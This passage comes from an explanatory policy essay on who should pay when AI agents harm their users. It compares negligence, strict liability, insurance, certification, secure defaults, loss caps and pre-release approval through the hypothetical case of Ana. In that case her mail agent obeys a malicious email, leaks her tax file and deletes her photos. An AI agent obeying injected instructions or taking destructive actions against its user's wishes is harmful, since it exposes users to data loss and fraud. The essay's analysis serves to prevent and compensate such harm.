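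A refund also replaces stolen money, but it can't get Ana's tax file back from a stranger, and her photos may be gone for good. Banks are supervised businesses with enough capital to pay most claims, whereas an agent may depend on a start-up, a skill written by a hobbyist and a free model. The evidence from banking therefore supports liability most strongly for failures that are common and easy to measure, such as unwanted purchases. It is a weaker guide to rare leaks, and it can't show how companies would treat dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

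### The fear of finding something

One argument for no-fault liability was that victims can use a developer's own safety research against it in court. The research may show that the model could cause the harm and that the developer knew it. If the developer ignored the danger, a court may add punitive damages to the compensation. Ramakrishnan therefore expects lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He thinks the problem is especially serious for advanced AI because society depends on a few companies to discover the dangers of their own products, and no American regulator requires them to test those products, as car and chemical manufacturers must.

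Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve this, because evidence of fault would still increase damages and victims would still have to prove what caused the harm. A developer might therefore benefit from leaving no evidence. If criminals attack a company using a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer's logs may show this. If the developer has published the weights, the victim may never learn which model the criminals used. Under negligence, a court could find that publishing the weights was itself careless, which gives the developer a reason not to publish them that strict liability does not.

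The legal scholar Gabriel Weil favours strict liability for a different reason. Someone claiming negligence usually points to a precaution that the defendant should have taken, but there may be none against behaviour that nobody can predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a product can be careless in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. That is a good answer for a model that encourages suicide, but it helps Ana less because few juries would find it careless to release a useful mail assistant at all.

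Cash machines provide some evidence against Ramakrishnan's worry. British banks rarely had to pay, yet Anderson noted that they kept no central records of complaints and so couldn't monitor patterns of fraud. A government minister said in 1992 that errors affected at most two in three million withdrawals. Pressure from a lawsuit by hundreds of customers later raised that estimate to one in 34,000. So companies can also stay ignorant when nobody holds them liable, and lawsuits can reveal facts. The worry is also weaker for prompt injection, because the problem is widely known and developers already test for it.

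Ramakrishnan suggests that lawmakers could impose extra damages when a developer harmed someone and either hadn't made reasonable efforts to discover and disclose the harm or hadn't hired independent investigators. Haykel considers a nearly opposite approach, giving companies immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity would remove companies' fear of creating evidence, but Ana would need another source of compensation. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs, and to let independent experts check that they do.

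### Suppliers with little to lose

Suppose a supplier worth 50,000 euros has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1 million euros. The expected loss is 10,000 euros. But the supplier can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of 50,000, or 500 euros. It has no financial reason to spend more than 500 euros on prevention, even if spending 5,000 would remove the danger. If the loss fell on 100 users who each lost 10,000 euros, as Ana did, they would recover at most 5% of it.

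The supplier also gains nothing by reducing a possible loss from 5 million to 1 million, since either would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan adds that a company facing a ruinous judgment may gamble on a riskier product, because success might save it and failure would cost it little more.

He argues that negligence gives such companies a better incentive than strict liability. Suppose the supplier could halve the 1% chance of harm for 400 euros. Under strict liability, this would reduce its exposure from 500 to 250 euros, so it would spend 400 euros to save 250. If the precaution counted as reasonable care, a negligence rule would reduce its exposure to zero, so it would spend 400 euros to save 500. But users would then have no claim if the harm still occurred, which would have a 0.5% chance.

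### What insurers will cover

Insurance could let a small supplier pay for a large loss, and an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to demand safeguards. Compulsory insurance would work only if insurers were willing to sell it, and in 2026 many are cautious. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers haven't checked theirs.

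Even without an exclusion, a company may not be covered. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which most insurers' policies don't mention AI, so the parties may dispute claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Companies now use AI for everyday jobs such as drafting advertisements and screening job applicants (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*), so an exclusion for any loss connected with AI could remove much of a company's ordinary cover.

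Insurers prefer losses that happen independently, but one malicious email can fool thousands of agents that run on the same model. Anderson recalls that researchers asked in 2005 whether computer worms had held back cyber insurance for the same reason. He adds that laws requiring companies to report data breaches later helped that market, because writing to five million customers costs enough to be worth insuring. So a clear legal duty can create demand for insurance as well as give companies a reason to take care.

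A few insurers have begun to cover AI directly. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. That condition could exclude Ana's case, because an agent that had always obeyed one malicious email in a thousand would not have become worse. The American start-up AIUC comes closer to what Ana needed by combining insurance for agents with a safety standard and independent tests for failures such as data leaks and unsafe tool use.

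Insurers have changed security practices before. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require a second login step and secure backups. These requirements may help less with AI agents. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. The article covers an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers other evidence about AI risks.

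Liability insurance also covers only what a company legally owes, so it can enforce a duty to pay but can't replace one. If a contract caps Ana's claim at 120 dollars, her deployer's insurer has little reason to insist on a sandbox to protect her.

### Delayed products and the advantage of size

Liability can hold back useful products, but the evidence is mixed. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied the 1990s lawsuits that drove raw-material suppliers out of the medical implant market. They found that new implant patents fell by about a third compared with other medical devices, although the suppliers' own patenting barely changed. Model developers might similarly respond to liability by refusing to serve risky products, and the deployers and users of those products would bear much of the loss.

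In an earlier study, however, Galasso and Luo found that there were fewer new medical-device patents in American states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. One explanation is that doctors who are less afraid of being sued have less reason to buy safer equipment. By the same logic, liability for agents could increase demand for better sandboxes, as the British refund rule appears to have done for anti-fraud technology.

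Large firms can spread the fixed cost of safeguards over more customers, but the British regulator found no evidence that the refund rule had driven firms out of the market, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). Frontier Economics found that most firms could absorb the cost in the short term, though some found it harder than others, and that the longer-term effects on competition and innovation were uncertain. These payment firms already had compliance staff, so a five-person deployer would probably find the same burden harder to bear.

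No published study appears to have measured whether liability has delayed an agent's release or pushed a small deployer out of business. Europe's new product liability rules may eventually provide some evidence. But companies that launch agents later in Europe than in America could also be responding to the AI Act or the GDPR, so researchers will find it hard to isolate the effect of liability.

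## The policy options compared

Lawmakers will have to choose rules for agents before anyone has that evidence. Members of the US Congress have proposed several bills since June 2026, but none of those described here would clearly cover Ana's loss. Some protect outsiders, and others deal with dangers far larger than a stolen tax file. Older laws on payments, connected devices and self-driving cars have rules that would help her more. Any of the bills not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

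### Negligence with a safe harbour

Under this rule, a careless company would have to compensate its users, but a company that had met a recognised standard would have a defence. Since 2018, an Ohio law has given companies a similar defence against negligence suits over data breaches if they can show that they followed an established security framework.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and tested their models. VentureBeat reports that the protection would not cover non-professional use, and that doctors and lawyers who rely on AI would remain liable to their clients. The bill would probably not change Ana's claims. Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project advised on the bill and tentatively endorsed it, but he objected that a company could keep its specifications secret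 by accepting liability. This gap would reduce transparency but do little harm to injured users, who could still sue the company.

A safe harbour needs a standard, and there is no settled one for agents. In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also asked for comments on how systems should identify an agent and check what it may do. Any resulting standards will be voluntary, and the initiative doesn't address who pays for a loss.

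Singapore has gone further in describing good practice. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it, make particular people accountable for it, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also advises them to test and monitor their agents, and to give users the information and training to use them responsibly. Training suits a company's employees better than someone like Ana, who bought a subscription. The framework is also voluntary and gives users no new legal claim, though a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful deployer does.

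The main weakness of a safe harbour is that it can keep protecting a company after its requirements are out of date. A deployer that has met every requirement has no legal reason to respond to an attack discovered the following month, and its users get no compensation if that attack succeeds. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for governing the most advanced AI, argues that liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor" would give the blueprint's other obligations consequences. A narrower safe harbour could protect a compliant company from fines and punitive damages but still make it compensate users.

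### Strict liability for the seller

The law could instead require the seller of an agent to repay any loss the agent causes by leaking or deleting data against its user's wishes, even if the seller was not careless. No contract could limit this duty. The seller could recover money from the model developer or component supplier whose part had failed, but Ana would have to deal with only one company. The EU's product liability rules already come close to this policy for her private photos.

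The American proposals put liability elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of frontier AI strictly liable. The institute compares their work to blasting and storing explosives. That comparison fits a model that helps someone build a bioweapon much better than an assistant that sorts mail. The institute also argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms. These arguments apply more widely. If Ana's deployer has signed such a contract, its right to recover from the developer may be worthless unless the law overrides those terms.

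In the House of Representatives, Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

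Protecting only third parties would have an odd result in Ana's case. If her agent had leaked the client records, the clients could have sued the model developer under the SAFE AI Act's liability rule. Ana, who lost more than any of them, would probably have no claim because she was the user. She might argue that she is a third party to the model developer because she dealt only with the deployer. Lawmakers could settle the question by naming users in the bill.

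Strict liability for sellers has two gaps. A small seller may be unable to pay damages, and an open-source agent downloaded for free has no seller.

### Secure defaults required by law

A legislature could also ban unsafe settings. For example, it could require every consumer agent to keep deleted files for 30 days and to ask before sending an attachment to a new recipient, unless the user has switched these protections off after a plain explanation. A regulator would test products and fine the companies that break the rule.

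Since April 2024, Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer connected devices such as cameras and smart speakers, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. California has required reasonable security in connected devices since 2020, but its law expressly gives consumers no right to sue. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose a general duty of secure defaults from December 2027.

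An inspector can check a default password in minutes. Some protections for agents are nearly as easy to check. For example, an inspector can tell the agent to delete a folder, then check whether the folder can be recovered. Resistance to prompt injection is much harder to write into a rule. Default protections also cost little for each extra user once built, so a volunteer project could adopt them more easily than it could pay damages.

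Deven Desai and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology prefer technical solutions over new legal rules modelled on those for human agents. According to The Regulatory Review, they argue that the software connecting an AI agent to outside services can constrain it more firmly than the law constrains people. That is a good argument for sandboxes, but companies that don't bear their users' losses may not build them without a legal duty. The weakness of a defaults law is that it doesn't compensate people harmed by a permitted agent.

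### Records and permissions that users can withdraw

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to a law about agents like Ana's. Warner released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It was then before the Senate's commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft, covers agents that act for a user on large online platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million American users in a month. These platforms would have to let users send an agent in their place. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill also aims to stop platforms from offering "double agents", assistants that appear to serve the user but really serve the platform.

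In return, agents would have to protect their users' data, avoid foreseeable harm to them, follow their directions and reasonable expectations, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. They would have to record their actions as they happened and show users the records on request. Users could withdraw an agent's permission at any time. An agent would need the user's specific consent to pass its authority to another company's agent. In the earlier example, Ana would have had to consent before a translation agent she had never heard of could get access to her accounts.

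No contract or user approval could waive these duties. A deployer couldn't avoid them with terms that make the user responsible for every action, and it would still have to take care after Ana clicked "always allow".

But the draft gives Ana no right to sue. She could complain to the FTC, which could remove the provider from its register or seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation. Under its existing powers, the FTC could also ask a court to make the company compensate users, but Ana couldn't force the FTC to do this. A deregistered provider might still keep some business because the FTC couldn't stop platforms from using it, according to CyberScoop.

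Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the introduced bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands its user or follows a prompt injection. The firm's example is an agent asked to "book a good hotel in New York" that books one far more expensive than the user expected. The discussion draft creates a working group on harm from agents' mistakes and misuse, but the group covers only harm to businesses and the government.

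Because the bill focuses on platforms, it would probably cover Ana's mailbox if a large provider hosts it, but probably not the folder on her own disk. The bill also treats someone who runs an agent for their own use as a provider. A person who runs OpenClaw at home and connects it to a large platform through the new interfaces would have to register with the FTC and would owe themselves all the duties a provider owes its users.

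### Certification, with insurance or a bond

The law could also require a provider to pass an outside inspection before its agent can access users' accounts. Warner's draft instead makes certification optional. The FTC could recognise independent certifiers, and it would presume that a certified provider had met its duties unless someone showed otherwise. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but it could still depend financially on the industry as a whole.

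Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, make certification the condition for access. They ask who should decide whether a user may let an agent operate an account. If the platform decides, it can wait until users and agent companies have invested in the arrangement and then block the agent or demand a share of the profits. Knowing this, they invest too little. If the user decides, the agent company has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and to other people. Zhang and Xu's answer is "Certified Delegation", which creates rights as well as duties:

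| Party | Duties | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Authorise the agent explicitly, and only for things the account holder may do personally | Use a certified agent and withdraw its authority |
| Agent provider | Stay within that authority, keep auditable records, take no more data than the task needs, respect limits on traffic, reduce security risks | Enter platforms through a protected route |
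| Platform | Admit certified agents, even though they are automated | Refuse agents that lack certification or break its conditions |

In simulations, this arrangement wastes less value than letting either side decide alone. The simulations illustrate a theoretical model and don't estimate what would happen on any real platform. The risks in the model also fall mainly on platforms and outsiders, so the model doesn't show how much protection the account holder needs.

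The threat of losing platform access still helps protect users because it deters even a company with no money. A start-up that one large judgment would bankrupt has little to fear from a second, but it can't survive if every major platform blocks its agent.

Certification alone wouldn't compensate Ana, but the law could also require each certified provider to carry insurance or post a bond, a sum that a bonding company promises to pay if the provider doesn't. California requires a 25,000-dollar bond from building contractors. A bond of that size might help a single homeowner, but if a malicious email hit 50 customers of one small deployer and each lost 10,000 euros, as Ana did, they would get only 500 dollars each. Insurance could pay more, but insurers are wary of many losses at once. Certification fees would also favour large companies, and a volunteer project would have nobody to pay them.

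### A limit on the user's loss

EU payment law generally caps a customer's loss from an unauthorised payment at 50 euros, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A similar law for AI agents could cap a user's loss at, for example, 500 euros when an agent acts outside the user's instructions. The deployer would pay the rest unless it could prove that the user was grossly negligent. None of the bills described here contains such a cap.

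The law would need to define gross carelessness precisely. An engineer who disables a sandbox after a clear warning might qualify. Someone who clicks a button that the deployer designed to stop constant prompts should not qualify, or the exception would cover most users.

Lost files are a problem for this rule because their value is hard to check and a 500-euro limit would give Ana too little reason to buy the backup in the earlier example. If the law excluded files that a backup would have restored, many users would get much less than the headline limit suggested.

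### Approval before release

The most intrusive rule would stop a company from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would do this, using independent organisations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that looked unacceptably dangerous. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

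The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November, before the discussion draft. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the Act a "floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to protect users more strongly. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The Secure AI Development Act, part of Warner's package, takes a lighter approach. According to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), it would require developers to test the most advanced models in a secure environment before deployment and create a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

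The Institute for Security and Technology warns that government testing by CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. But it suggests that government testing might work better than a new market of private assessors while there are only about five frontier laboratories.

Government approval could still help users if the tests covered prompt injection and accidental deletion. But the government would test only the model, and Ana's deployer added the harness later. A deployer can run an approved model without a sandbox as easily as an unapproved one. Extending approval to every harness and skill would require inspectors for thousands of products that change weekly.

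### What Britain did for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with a similar question, because the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car isn't really driving it. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, that person, called the "user-in-charge", can't be guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives. A company called the "authorised self-driving entity", often the manufacturer, is responsible for the car's behaviour, and the government can fine the company or suspend the feature. The user-in-charge still has to insure the car and take over when the car signals them to, provided they have enough time. The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

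Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer pays anyone injured, including the person in the seat, if the car caused the crash while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. It can refuse the policyholder's own claim if the crash resulted from software changes that the policy forbids.

Responsibility for an AI agent's actions should fall on whoever makes the decision. If a deployer's software approves a command without showing it to Ana, the deployer should be responsible for that approval, much as the carmaker is responsible for a turn the car makes itself. Ana would still be responsible for her own choices, such as disabling a protection after a plain warning. Just as the British rule requires a takeover request to leave the driver enough time, a permission prompt should count against Ana only if it gave her a fair chance to understand what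 she was approving.

Copying the 2018 law directly wouldn't help her much, though, because it doesn't cover property in the custody of the insured person or whoever is in charge of the car. A policyholder riding in their own car could therefore claim for a broken leg but not for the laptop they were carrying. When an agent causes harm, the user's own files are often all that is lost. Inspectors can also test a car feature that works only on motorways far more thoroughly than an agent that might do anything its user asks.

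### The options side by side

| Option | Does the user get paid? | Who gains a reason to prevent harm? | How hard is proof? | Small and open-source suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence with a safe harbour | Only if the company missed the standard | Deployers and developers, up to the standard | Moderate: breach and cause | Manageable if the standard is cheap to meet |
| Strict liability for the seller | Yes, if the seller can pay | Seller, then its suppliers | Fairly easy for the user; harder between companies | Small sellers need insurance; free agents fall outside |
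| Secure defaults | No | Deployer | Easy for a regulator to test | Modest engineering cost |
| Records and revocable permissions | No, but other claims become easier | Deployer, to a limited extent | Makes every other claim easier to prove | Storage and privacy costs |
| Certification with insurance or a bond | Up to the sum insured | Provider and insurer | Depends on the policy | Fees favour large firms |
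| Limit on the user's loss | Yes, above the limit | Deployer; the user keeps a small stake | Easy, apart from the value of files | Heavy burden without insurance |
| Approval before release | No | Model developer | None for the user; hard for the regulator | Light if it covers only frontier models |

Several of these rules depend on one another. A limit on the user's loss gives little protection unless someone else has both a duty to pay and the money to do so, so it should be combined with strict liability and insurance. Secure defaults can serve as the standard for a safe harbour. Records are useful under every rule. Approval of frontier models could also be combined with any of the other rules, since it applies to a different part of the system.

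A full safe harbour would excuse a careful company from damages that strict liability would require it to pay. Lawmakers who want both would have to limit the safe harbour to fines and punitive damages.

### Ana's case under two combinations

The lighter combination is negligence with a safe harbour, secure defaults and compulsory records. Suppose the standard requires a sandbox and reversible deletion, and the law overrides the contractual cap and the economic loss rule. If Ana's deployer complies, her folder survives, but the tax file still leaks through her mailbox. She bears the 5,000 euros of fraud losses because the deployer met the standard. If the deployer leaves out the sandbox, she loses 10,000 euros but can use the records to prove the omission. She recovers 7,000 after a 30% reduction for her own fault, which leaves her with a loss of 3,000. She is 2,000 euros worse off with the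 compliant deployer, although the total harm is half as large. A standard that also required approval for attachments to new recipients would probably have stopped the leak.

The stronger combination makes the seller strictly liable, limits Ana's share of the loss to 500 euros and requires the seller to carry insurance. Ana receives 9,500 euros, assuming that choosing "always allow" doesn't count as gross carelessness. If the companies then divide that sum in the proportions from the earlier example, the deployer or its insurer recovers about 3,370 euros from the model developer and about 610 from the skill's author and the marketplace together, and bears the remaining 5,520 or so.

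| Combination | Total loss | Companies pay | Ana bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter, deployer complies | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Lighter, no sandbox | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Stronger | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Stronger, with secure defaults added | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |

The stronger combination costs more up front. With the 1% yearly risk from the earlier example, the insurer would expect to pay 95 euros per user per year, before its own costs and any recovery from suppliers. That is about 40% of a year's subscription at 20 euros a month. A sandbox that cost 20 euros and halved the risk would save the insurer 47.50 euros, so the insurer would have good reason to require one before selling the policy.
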